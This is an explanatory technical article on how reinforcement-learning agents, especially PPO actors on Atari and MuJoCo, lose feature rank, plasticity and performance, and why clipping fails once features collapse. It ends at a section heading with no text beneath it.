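# Representation and performance collapse in reinforcement learning: recovery, reliability and early detection

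## How an agent is trained by reinforcement, and what its representation is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers have used it to train game players, robot controllers and large language models. In most modern systems, a neural network picks the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that earned reward more likely. Sometimes an agent that has learned to play well loses the internal features its network uses to distinguish situations. Its score drops, and further training of the same kind may not restore it.

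Phoenix, an Atari shooting game, is a useful example because researchers have watched agents collapse on it. The player must shoot through waves of birds while dodging their bombs, then reach and shoot an alien pilot. The Farama Foundation's *Phoenix* page, which documents the research version, lists eight actions: do nothing, fire, push the joystick right, left or down, and each of those three together with fire. The agent receives the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) shrank the image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked four frames, which helps because a single frame does not show which way a bomb is moving. This stack is the state. After each action the game returns a reward, here +1 whenever the agent scores, however many points the hit was worth. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to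 the end of the game, and the agent's task is to maximise it.

Two networks do the work. The policy network, or actor, takes in a state $s$ and puts out a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each of the eight actions $a$; the agent then draws its action at random from those probabilities. The value network, or critic, takes in the same state and puts out a single number, a prediction of the return from there on. The critic never chooses anything. It supplies a par score. Suppose it predicts 12 for some screen, the agent happens to fire, and the rest of the game brings 15. Firing beat par by 3, and that difference is an estimate of the action's advantage. Training makes actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. (In practice the estimate blends observed rewards with the critic's predictions for later states, and it discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step. At the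 usual 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent.)

Training alternates between playing the game and adjusting the policy. In the Atari experiments of Moalla and colleagues, eight copies of the game run in parallel for 128 actions each, giving a batch of 1,024 steps. The algorithm computes the advantages, splits the batch into minibatches of 256 and takes one gradient step on each, so each pass over the batch, or epoch, consists of four gradient steps. After several epochs, it discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

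### Data and targets that move

A network that learns to label photographs trains on a fixed data set, but a reinforcement learner produces its own data, which change as it learns. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three sources of this non-stationarity, all of them present even when the rules of the game never change. First, the states the agent visits change. For example, a random policy that dies in the first wave of Phoenix sees no screens from the second wave until it improves. Second, the true values change, because the same opening screen is worth more when the agent will survive for longer. Third, the critic's training targets contain the critic's own predictions (a practice known as bootstrapping), so they would drift for a while even under a frozen policy. The actor's training signal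 changes too, because its advantages are measured against a baseline that rises as the policy improves.

Obsolete data can have a lasting effect on a network, even after training continues on correct data. Igl and colleagues tested this with an image classifier instead of a game-playing agent. They trained it for 1,000 epochs on data that was incomplete or falsely labelled, then for 1,500 on the full, correct data. Its final accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but its accuracy on new images stayed clearly lower than that of a network trained on correct data throughout. Accuracy on new images had also levelled off, so more training on correct data was not repairing it.

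Moving targets seem to be the main cause of inactive units in DQN, an older game-playing agent that learns the value of each action and has no separate actor. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that inactive units still multiplied when DQN trained on a fixed archive of recorded play, which kept the inputs from shifting. Fixing the targets as well reduced their number. This finding may not hold for the actor in an actor-critic agent, because the actor does not learn by fitting bootstrapped values.

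All of this matters more when each batch is reused. New play takes time to collect, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the evidence on actor collapse, trains for several epochs on each batch. The original PPO settings were 3 epochs per batch on Atari and 10 on simulated robots. Each additional epoch fits the weights more tightly to a sample of play that is about to go out of date, and training on the next batch starts from those weights. Moalla and colleagues control this effect by varying the number of epochs, comparing 4, 6 and 8 on Atari, which at their batch size means 16, 24 or 32 gradient steps before any new play is collected. They prefer this to other ways of controlling the effect because, in principle, clipping (explained below) keeps the best policy reachable from a batch the same regardless of the number of steps.

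### The trust region and the clipped objective

Repeated steps on one batch carry a more immediate danger. The batch describes the states that the old policy visited, and a policy that has moved far from the old one will visit others. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made the problem exact. The true gain from a new policy equals the sum of its actions' advantages over the states that the *new* policy visits. Nobody knows those visits before playing, so the method substitutes the old policy's visits and calls the result a surrogate, $L$. At the old policy the surrogate and the true performance $\eta$ agree in both value and slope. Further away, the gap between them obeys a bound:

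$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. $\alpha$ is the largest change in the policy at any state, where the change at a state is half the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities. For example, if the probability of firing rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the probabilities of the other actions fall by a total of 0.1, the change at that state is 0.1.

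The surrogate's predicted gain grows roughly in proportion to the policy change, while the possible error grows with the square of that change, so a step ten times smaller has a worst-case error a hundred times smaller. Improvement therefore becomes predictable when the steps are small enough. A trust region is the neighbourhood of the old policy within which one is willing to rely on the surrogate.

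The bound gives only a weak guarantee in practice. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the fraction is 39,600 times $M$, and even with a change of 0.01 the error can still be about four times the largest advantage. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that steps obeying the bound would be very small. Their working algorithm instead caps the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), so it follows the theorem's reasoning but lacks its guarantee. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the same kind of bound to train language models.

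PPO replaces the cap with something cheaper. In its common form, PPO-Clip, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, the actor maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \bar{r}_t A_t\big), \qquad \bar{r}_t = \min\big(\max(r_t,\,1-\epsilon),\,1+\epsilon\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the actor's weights, and the objective is an average over the $N$ steps in the batch. $A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action taken at step $t$. The objective depends on $\theta$ only through the ratio $r_t$, which is the probability of that action under the current weights divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch. The ratio therefore starts at exactly 1. The clipped ratio $\bar{r}_t$ is $r_t$ with values outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ set to the nearest end of that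 range. The experimenter chooses the clip limit $\epsilon$, often 0.1 or 0.2.

Suppose firing had probability 0.5 on some screen, turned out to have an advantage of +1, and the clip limit is 0.2. Gradient steps push the probability up until it reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that point the term stays at 1.2 whatever the weights do, its slope is zero, and this sample no longer pushes. With an advantage of −1 the push downward stops at 0.4. Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided, as the remaining cases show:

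| Advantage | New probability (old: 0.5) | Ratio | Term in the objective | Push from this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 | up |
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | up |
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.9 | down |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −1.3 | down |

The update still pushes back a probability that has moved in the wrong direction, however far it has gone, but it does not pull one that has overshot in the right direction back to the limit. Because the limit applies to a ratio, it is much tighter in absolute terms for rare actions. An action with probability 0.01 may rise only to 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1 without being clipped.

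Clipping performed best when Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated-robot tasks, with three runs of each and 10 epochs per batch. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, a clip limit of 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, though it was negative only because of a very poor result on one task. Despite the word *proximal* in the algorithm's name, clipping does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. It removes a sample's incentive to move a probability further, but the probability can still move because all states share the same weights, so an update for one screen also shifts the probabilities on others. This is how the method fails once the features degrade.

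### The representation and its rank

The actor for Phoenix passes the stacked frames through three convolutional layers and then a layer of 512 units. The 512 activations of this last hidden layer, $\phi(s)$, are the representation, or features, of the state. For each of the eight actions, the output layer takes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant (the bias). It then turns the eight totals into probabilities. If two screens have the same features, the policy gives them the same action probabilities whatever the output weights are, so the agent cannot learn to dodge on one and fire on the other.

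Identical features are the extreme case. More commonly the features of different states crowd into a few directions of the 512-dimensional space, and as Klein, Miklautz and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, this can place dissimilar states close together and make it harder to learn different outputs for them. The feature rank measures the crowding. Write the features of a batch as a table $\Phi$ with one row per state and one column per unit, 1,024 by 512 for Phoenix. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how much of the variation each one carries; the amount along direction $j$ is the square of its singular value $\sigma_j$. The 99% approximate rank is the smallest number $k$ of leading directions that together carry more than 99 percent:

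$$\text{rank}(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\Big\}$$

where $D$ is the width of the layer. Say four directions carry 95, 4.5, 0.4 and 0.1 percent of the variance. The first alone falls short at 95 percent, the first two reach 99.5, and the rank is 2. (A popular variant leaves the singular values unsquared and would give 4 for the same features, so ranks from different papers are not directly comparable.) Strictly speaking, the formula measures variation around zero, since nobody subtracts the average feature vector first. A large component common to all states thus takes up a direction of its own.

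If the rank were 1, the features of every state would be multiples of one fixed vector. As the screen changed, the eight totals could then change only in fixed proportion to one another, and the agent would have only one number to represent everything about the game.

### Dead units

Features can also disappear one unit at a time. Most units in the Atari networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, the pre-activation $z$, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. Take a unit with a bias of −5 whose weighted inputs never add up to more than 3. Its pre-activation is at most −2, so it outputs 0 on every screen in the batch and is called dead. A slightly larger weight would still give 0, so the slope of the output with respect to the incoming weights is zero and gradient descent does not change them. The gradient for the outgoing weights is also zero,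 because it is proportional to the unit's output. The tanh units common in robot-control networks die by sticking near −1 or +1, where the curve is almost flat. Moalla and colleagues count a tanh unit as dead when its output varies across the batch with a standard deviation below 0.001.

A unit counts as dead only relative to a given batch. It can revive if earlier layers change its inputs or new states activate it, but this is unlikely. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier and found that few of the units that went silent early ever recovered. They attribute this to the noise in gradient descent, which changes the weights of live units and sometimes kills them, but leaves dead units unchanged. When they instead updated small networks using only random noise, applied equally to all weights, including those of dead units, far fewer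 units stayed dead. The pattern also holds in reinforcement learning, despite the stream of new states. Sokar and colleagues found that silent units in DQN mostly stayed silent for the rest of training, and that deleting them did not affect the agent's score.

In the table $\Phi$, a dead ReLU unit is a column of zeros, so the feature rank cannot exceed the number of live units. If 510 of the 512 units are dead, the rank is at most 2. The rank can also be low when no units are dead. If the outputs of all 512 units are proportional to one another, the rank is 1, and counting dead units would not detect this loss.

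## What counts as collapse, and what only resembles it

Whether low feature rank or a large number of dead units counts as collapse depends on what the network can no longer do. Researchers have used "collapse" for the loss of quite different abilities.

Representation collapse occurs when a network's features become so alike that it can no longer distinguish states that call for different actions or different predictions of the return. Performance collapse is a large and lasting fall in the reward an agent earns after it has learned to earn more, so the term does not apply to an agent that never learned to score. A network has lost plasticity when it learns something new less well than a fresh network of the same design would. Watching the agent play is not enough to detect this.

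Klein and colleagues found no single accepted definition of plasticity loss. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, separate the ability to fit new training data from the ability to generalise to unseen examples. The image classifier that Igl and colleagues first trained on faulty data had mainly lost the ability to generalise. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually use "plasticity loss" to mean losing the ability to fit new data.

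### How the notions arose

Concern about rank began with value-learning agents such as DQN. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues tracked the effective rank of these agents' features, using the variant with unsquared singular values. In agents that learned from a fixed archive of play, the rank fell after an initial learning period, and on Atari it ended between 20 and 100 for a layer of 512 units. Scores generally fell with it. An archive four times as large did not prevent the decline. In agents that collected their own data, the rank fell sooner when they took more gradient steps per step of play. Kumar and colleagues called this implicit under-parameterization because a large network ends up behaving like a small one.

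They attributed the collapse to bootstrapping, in which the network learns from its own predictions. In a simplified model, each round of fitting adds the rewards again and carries over a fraction of what the previous round learned. That fraction is larger for some patterns of value across states than for others. A pattern that keeps 0.9 per round grows towards 10 times its first-round size, while one that keeps 0.5 grows towards twice its first-round size, so the patterns that keep more outgrow the rest. When the network learned from complete observed returns instead, the rank did not collapse. Bootstrapping cannot be the only cause, though, because Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, saw rank collapse at high learning rates even in networks that only imitated recorded play.

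Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured directly what a network can still learn. Their test starts from a checkpoint with weights $\theta_t$. A second network $f$, with random weights and no training, supplies arbitrary targets. A copy of the checkpoint then trains for a fixed budget, 50,000 steps in their Atari tests, to reproduce the outputs of $f$ on screens from the agent's stored play. The result is the average error that remains:

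$$C(\theta_t) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\theta_t'}(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

where $g_{\theta_t'}$ is the copy after its training. Since $C$ is an error, a higher value means less capacity, and capacity loss is a rise in $C$ over the agent's life. The difference $C(\theta_t) - C(\theta_0)$, with $\theta_0$ the initial weights, turns the definition of plasticity loss into a number. (For an actor, whose outputs are probabilities, Moalla and colleagues replace the squared error with a KL divergence.)

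The targets are random because a network's own value targets can be too easy to fit. In a game that almost never gives a reward, a network that can only output zero would fit those targets almost perfectly, so it would look healthy if tested on them. The choice of targets and budget is still open, though, and different choices define capacity differently.

Three kinds of value-learning agent became modestly worse at the test in most games. In a simpler experiment, networks fitted 30 random targets, one after another, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks did worse on later targets, but networks with about a million weights benefited from having fitted the earlier ones.

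Lyle and colleagues also proposed a feature rank that takes less compute. It divides the feature table by the square root of the number of states, then counts the singular values above an absolute threshold. If those values are 10, 5 and 1 and the threshold is 0.01, the rank is 3. If every feature then shrinks ten-thousandfold, the rank drops to 0, but the effective rank of Kumar and colleagues does not change because it depends only on the proportions between the values. The feature rank can therefore detect features that shrink toward zero.

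Sokar and colleagues moved the attention from whole layers to single units. Their dormancy score compares a unit's average activity with that of its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at most a threshold $\tau$. If four units have average activities of 2, 1, 0.96 and 0.04, their mean is 1, so these numbers are also their scores. The last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025. At a threshold of zero, a dormant ReLU unit is a dead one. The score misses tanh units stuck near 1, which are highly active but carry no information.

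The number of dormant units in DQN grew faster when it took more gradient steps per environment step. To see whether dormant units affected learning, Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many of them to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. That network got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialized network kept improving on the same task.

### One without the others

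These losses often come together, but none of them implies the rest.

In experiments by Lyle and colleagues, several agents suffered representation collapse in games with rare rewards. One such game is Montezuma's Revenge, where a standard DQN variant never scored during training, so its performance could not fall. Representation collapse can also be temporary. In one run on a version of Pong with rarer rewards, the features collapsed early, then recovered during ordinary training before the agent solved the game.

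Gulcehre and colleagues produced performance collapse without a fall in rank. They trained an agent for 50 million frames and split it into two copies with identical weights. One copy stopped learning and only played, while the other learned from that play without ever acting. The learner's rank stayed flat while its score fell dramatically. When the learner fitted observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets, its rank rose and its score still fell, though by less in most games. The score probably fell because a learner that never acts cannot test its value estimates for actions the player seldom takes, so overestimates can go uncorrected.

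An agent can also lose plasticity while its feature rank and score look healthy. In games with frequent rewards, agents trained by Lyle and colleagues lost some ability to fit random targets, but their feature rank showed no consistent decline. An agent that plays its own game well but cannot learn a second one is an extreme case. It has lost only its plasticity, and the loss does no harm until the agent has to learn again.

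A low-rank representation that performs well has not collapsed. Gulcehre and colleagues compared DQN with imitation learning on the same recorded Atari games. DQN ended with a considerably lower rank, but it scored higher and was more robust when they shifted or rescaled the screen images during testing. Across a wide range of training settings, they found some agents with collapsed rank and top scores, and others with high rank and poor scores.

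### Entropy collapse, forgetting and primacy bias

Entropy measures how random a policy is. In state $s$ it is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

which is 0 when the policy is certain of its action and $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ when all eight Phoenix actions are equally likely. In a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages this entropy over the tokens of each response and then over responses. Entropy collapse is a fall of this average to a very low level. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the consequence: probability concentrates on a few tokens, the model stops trying new lines of reasoning, and training may settle early on a mediocre solution. The features need not suffer.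 A player that is certain what to do on every screen, and does something different on each, has almost no entropy and must have features that tell the screens apart.

An agent that acts at random everywhere has the opposite problem. The collapsed PPO agents of Moalla and colleagues had high entropy and gave nearly the same action probabilities on every screen. The variance of these probabilities across states reveals the problem, and in those agents it was zero. Average entropy alone would not reveal it, because a policy that splits its probability between different actions on different screens can have equally high entropy.

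Even zero variance does not prove that the features are gone. Lyle and colleagues contrast two networks that output zero for every input, one because its last-layer weights are zero and the other because all its ReLU units are dead. As policies, both would choose among the eight actions at random. The network with zero weights still has its features and can start learning at once, but the other can learn only through its biases. Telling them apart requires inspecting the features or running the capacity test.

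Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. It is almost the reverse of plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network whose weights are frozen, which forgets nothing but also cannot learn.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate forgetting from plasticity loss. They had Rainbow, a highly tuned descendant of DQN, cycle through five Atari games with 20 million frames on each visit, and never reset its network. They compared it with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything at each switch but always learns as well as it did the first time. Forgetting alone cannot make an agent do worse than this baseline. Rainbow did worse in most games and eventually stopped improving on some visits. In Alien, its weights changed less on every return,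 although its prediction errors stayed large. Abbas and colleagues suspect that both forgetting and plasticity loss were involved. The experiment had only five runs per game, and the outcome depended on how the task changed. When the agent cycled through variants of a single game, Freeway, it relearned faster each time and beat its earlier scores. In supervised tasks, Liu and Mou likewise found much milder plasticity loss when one task turned into the next gradually.

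A language model that garbles its tool calls (the structured text with which it runs a search or a program) but keeps its knowledge is harder to classify. If reward depends on working calls and stays low, this is performance collapse. If the model used to write valid calls, it has also lost an old skill. The surviving knowledge is evidence against a general representation collapse, though the states that matter for the format of a call might still have merged. Testing whether the model has lost plasticity requires retraining it. A checkpoint from before the trouble would be a better baseline for that test than a fresh network, which knows no language.

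In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define primacy bias by its cause, which is overfitting to early experience in a way that damages all later learning. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on only those points, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million new steps later, the agent had still not recovered. This was not performance collapse, because the agent had never learned to run.

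A failing agent may simply be exploring badly and collecting no useful data, a possibility that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) raises for reinforcement learning in general. Nikishin and colleagues ruled this out for an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step of play. They gave its stored data to a fresh copy of the same agent, which improved rapidly and came close to the best possible score. This showed that the data were good enough and that the first network could not learn from them.

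*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) treats primacy bias, capacity loss and implicit under-parameterization as aspects of plasticity loss. This is a fair description of the outcome, but plasticity can disappear without early overfitting, and no single symptom, whether dead units, large weights or low rank, accounts for every case.

In "model collapse," generative models train on text or images produced by earlier models, and their output loses variety and accuracy over successive generations. This has little in common with the notions above except the name. A fresh network avoids plasticity loss, but it would still have this problem if trained on the same data, because the data is the cause.

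### Why there is no agreed threshold

A single cut-off for feature rank is an unreliable test for collapse, because the rank also depends on the formula used to compute it and on the agent's design. In experiments by Gulcehre and colleagues, switching from ReLU to tanh units raised the final rank by about 67 on average, and cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by about 54.

The same rank can also mean different things at different points in training. When DQN learned from recorded play, its rank often dropped very low within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the network learned simple behaviour. This early drop didn't hurt the score. The rank then climbed as the agent learned to play well. In some runs it later fell again, often to 1, and the score usually fell too. Few units were dead during the early drop and many were dead during the late one, so low rank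 combined with many dead units identifies a condition that low rank alone does not.

For Atari, Moalla and colleagues tentatively place the threshold for collapse at single-digit ranks, and they suggest a connection with the number of actions, which is eight or more in their games. The connection is plausible because a low rank ties the actions' scores together, but it is not a strict limit. If the features of all screens lay on a ring in a plane, suitable output weights and biases could make each of eight actions score highest on its own stretch of the ring. A policy of rank 2 could therefore in principle still use every action sensibly, but it could not freely change its response to one screen without disturbing its response to others.

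A representation's rank may be high enough for a policy that will never train again but too low for one that must learn a new task. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that the compression that helps a network generalise on its current task also pushes it towards duplicate units, which stay alike because they receive the same updates. When their image classifiers learned 40 tasks in sequence, duplicate or dead units became more common as accuracy on the training images fell.

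## How the representation and the policy of a PPO agent collapse together

Most of the evidence on falling feature rank comes from networks that predict returns. Moalla and colleagues were the first to track feature rank and capacity in a PPO agent, including its actor. They found that the actor's features and score can collapse together, and that PPO's clipping stops limiting changes to the policy at about the same time.

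### The experiments

Moalla and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games and on four simulated bodies (an ant, a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper) in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Five of the games form a standard subset, and the sixth, Gravitar, rarely gives a reward. For each body, they trained networks with tanh units and networks with ReLUs, for a total of eight MuJoCo configurations. The networks had the sizes and settings of the original PPO experiments, and training lasted 100 million frames on Atari and 5 million on MuJoCo. To vary the strength of non-stationarity, they compared 4, 6 and 8 epochs per batch on Atari and 10, 15 and 20 on MuJoCo. They ran every setting with five random seeds.

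| Finding | Atari | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's pre-activations grow | 6 of 6 games | 8 of 8 configurations |
| The actor's feature rank declines | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 configurations |
| Performance collapses | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 bodies |

Q*bert was the exception on Atari, where neither rank nor score fell except in one run that collapsed at the start. In two other games the rank declined but the score did not, at least within the training budget. A declining rank is therefore more common than a collapsing score.

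More epochs made the collapse happen sooner, but agents trained with the standard 4 epochs, a setting many people use, also collapsed on Phoenix when training continued to 200 million steps. The same happened in three longer runs on Name This Game, another Atari title. Steadily raising the clip limit made the collapse come sooner in some cases and later in others. Moalla and colleagues also reproduced the collapse with a second, widely used implementation of PPO to rule out a bug in their own code, and they published the logs and checkpoints of all runs.

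### From growing pre-activations to a policy that ignores the screen

On Phoenix, the pre-activations of the actor's last hidden layer grow throughout training, starting long before the score collapses. At some point the feature rank starts to fall. Units die, more than 510 of the 512 in the worst runs, and the rank drops to single digits. The score collapses at about the same time. With more epochs, the pre-activations grow faster and the rank falls sooner.

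Growth in the pre-activations is plausibly linked to the death of units, though Moalla and colleagues leave the underlying cause as an open question. A ReLU whose pre-activation falls far below zero on every screen is dead, and large pre-activations make this possible. As units die, they stop contributing to the size of the feature vector, so that size may look stable while the pre-activations explode.

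The critic does not seem to have caused the policy's collapse on Phoenix, because the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed. In most environments, the critic's rank fell only after the agent had begun to play badly and rewards had become scarcer. But in Gravitar, where rewards are scarce from the beginning, the critic's rank collapsed before the actor's.

The dead units explain why the collapsed actor has high entropy yet responds the same way to every screen. When every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero, the eight totals are just the eight biases. The biases are the same on every screen, so the action probabilities are too. In the collapsed Atari agents, the probabilities were also nearly equal to one another, which puts the entropy close to its maximum of 2.08. The Atari training objective included a small bonus for entropy, which would have pushed the biases towards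 equality once nothing else could influence the output. On MuJoCo, where actions are continuous, the variance of the policy across states sometimes vanished and sometimes exploded.

The actor's capacity loss, the error that remains after it trains on random targets, also rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Over the same period, each batch improved the PPO objective less and less. The policy's entropy was high, so the cause was not that the agent kept repeating the same actions and had no new ones to learn from. Moalla and colleagues therefore attribute the shrinking gains to lost plasticity, and think that more training of the same kind cannot reverse the collapse.

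### Why clipping fails

Clipping failed to prevent a sudden change of this size. The clip limit on Atari was 0.1, so if clipping had confined the policy, few probability ratios would have fallen much below 0.9 or risen much above 1.1. Around the collapse, however, the ratios below 0.9 averaged far less than that. On MuJoCo the ratios diverged towards zero and infinity, and Moalla and colleagues had to limit them to between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{12}$ to compare them.

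To test whether extreme ratios accompany poor features, they took the 20 stretches of each run in which the low ratios were most extreme, up to 300 points per game, and plotted the ratios against rank, dead units and the size of the features. They found no significant relation among healthy representations. The ratios became clearly more extreme only where nearly all units were dead and the rank was very low. After a complete collapse, the ratios returned to the permitted range because the policy no longer changed.

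The reason lies in the way states share the output weights. For action $i$ in state $s$, the output layer computes a total $\ell_i(s)$, the product of the weights $w_i$ and the features $\phi(s)$, plus a bias. A gradient step on state $x$ changes $w_i$ in proportion to $\phi(x)$. Leaving the bias aside, the total in another state $y$ then changes by

$$\Delta \ell_i(y) = \eta\, g_i(x)\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)\big)$$

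where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i(x)$ is the slope of the objective with respect to $\ell_i(x)$. If the two feature vectors are perpendicular, their product is zero and the step leaves $y$ alone. Clipping works sample by sample, so it relies on something close to this being true for most pairs of states. When the rank falls, the feature vectors become collinear, meaning that they lie along the same line, and every step on $x$ also moves $y$. Clipping can switch off the gradient from $y$ itself but has no effect on what $x$ does to $y$.

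Wang, He and Tan had already proved in 2020 that a clipped sample's ratio keeps moving past the limit if the gradients of the unclipped samples point the same way. Moalla and colleagues give a reason why these gradients would align.

Their toy model reduces the actor to a single live feature, two actions and no biases. If $d$ is the output weight of action 1 minus that of action 2, the probability of action 1 is

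$$\pi(a_1|s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d\,\phi(s)}}$$

so the odds of action 1 against action 2 are $e^{d\,\phi(s)}$. That one number $d$ controls the policy in every state.

Let state $x$ have feature 1 and state $y$ feature 2, with $d=0$ at the start, so that action 1 has probability 0.5 in both states. The agent took action 1 in both, both advantages are +1, and the clip limit is 0.2, so clipping is meant to keep both probabilities at or below 0.6. At first both samples push $d$ up. The log-odds of action 1 grow twice as fast in $y$, so its probability there reaches 0.6 when it is only 0.55 in $x$. The sample from $y$ then contributes no gradient, but the one from $x$ keeps pushing $d$ up until the probability in $x$ is also 0.6. At that point the odds are 1.5 in $x$ and $1.5^2=2.25$ in $y$, which gives $y$ a probability of about 0.69 and a ratio of 1.38. Clipping does not pull $y$ back. The overshoot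 grows with the difference between the features: with a feature of 3, $y$ ends at 0.77, and with a feature of 10, at 0.98.

A negative feature causes a different failure, in which updates on the two states undo each other. If $y$ has feature −1, its odds are the inverse of those in $x$, so pushing $x$ up to 0.6 pushes $y$ down to 0.4, although action 1 was better than expected there as well. The next step on $y$ raises the probability in $y$ and lowers it in $x$. If the feature of $y$ is −2, steps on $y$ have the larger effect, and $y$ settles near 0.6 and $x$ near 0.45, below its starting value despite a positive advantage. Moalla and colleagues simulated feature ratios of 3 and −1 with a clip limit of 0.1, alternating 20 steps between the two states, and observed both the overshoot and the interference.

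The algebra shows that clipping cannot confine the policy once the features lie on a line. The model holds the features fixed, so it cannot explain how they came to lie on a line. Moalla and colleagues suspect a snowball effect, in which oversized policy changes damage the features further. That is reasonable, because an abrupt change in the policy also abruptly changes its training data, but the evidence is mostly that the policy changes and the feature damage occur together.

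### Interventions on the features

Better evidence comes from changing the features and seeing what happens to the policy. Moalla and colleagues designed a penalty for this purpose, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which extends the idea of a trust region from the action probabilities to the layer that feeds them:

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big\|z_\theta(s_t)-z_{\text{old}}(s_t)\big\|^2$$

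Here $z_\theta(s_t)$ is the vector of pre-activations of the last hidden layer under the current weights, and $z_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ is the same vector when the agent collected the batch. Training subtracts this penalty, times a coefficient, from the clipped objective. Suppose two units had pre-activations of 3 and −1 and now have 3.5 and −2. The penalty for that state is $0.5^2+1^2=1.25$. Most of it comes from the second unit, whose output stays at zero. A penalty on the outputs would not include this change, and it could not send a gradient through a dead unit.

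Moalla and colleagues set the coefficient to the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as the clipped objective, without tuning it. They also tried a version of the penalty that covers the pre-activations of all hidden layers. Each comparison pooled 15 runs, five for each number of epochs, on the tasks where the collapse had been worst.

On Phoenix and Name This Game, PFO shrank the pre-activations, left fewer units dead, raised the rank and lowered the capacity loss. The policy exceeded its clip limits by less, and no agent's performance collapsed any more. PFO also helped in the longer Phoenix runs with 4 epochs.

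Another intervention had the actor and critic share all layers except the last, so the shared layers received gradients from both objectives. The effect depended on how often the game gives rewards. In Phoenix and Name This Game, where rewards are frequent, sharing lowered the highest ranks and raised the lowest, the policy stayed closer to its limits, and the agents avoided the worst scores. In Gravitar, where rewards are sparse, the rank collapsed completely and the score collapsed with it. Because games differ in many ways besides their rewards, Moalla and colleagues went back to Phoenix and randomly deleted 90 percent of its rewards. Sharing now hurt, although it had helped in the ordinary game. This is good evidence that a critic trained on sparse rewards can ruin the features it shares with an actor. They caution that the pattern may not hold in comparisons between Atari games and MuJoCo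 tasks.

Whether these results show that bad features cause the collapse depends on what counts as bad. High rank alone does not seem to protect an agent, since sharing lowered the highest ranks in Phoenix and the scores improved. An agent seems to need only to avoid extremely low rank. The interventions also changed more than the features. The action probabilities are a function of the last hidden layer, so penalizing its movement also restrains the policy directly, and PFO might help partly because it makes the updates smaller. A comparison with a plain PPO agent whose policy moves equally little per batch would separate the two effects. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim mainly to the region around the collapse. They add that the deterioration builds up throughout training, so waiting for the score to fall before intervening is a poor idea.

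### The optimizer as a cause

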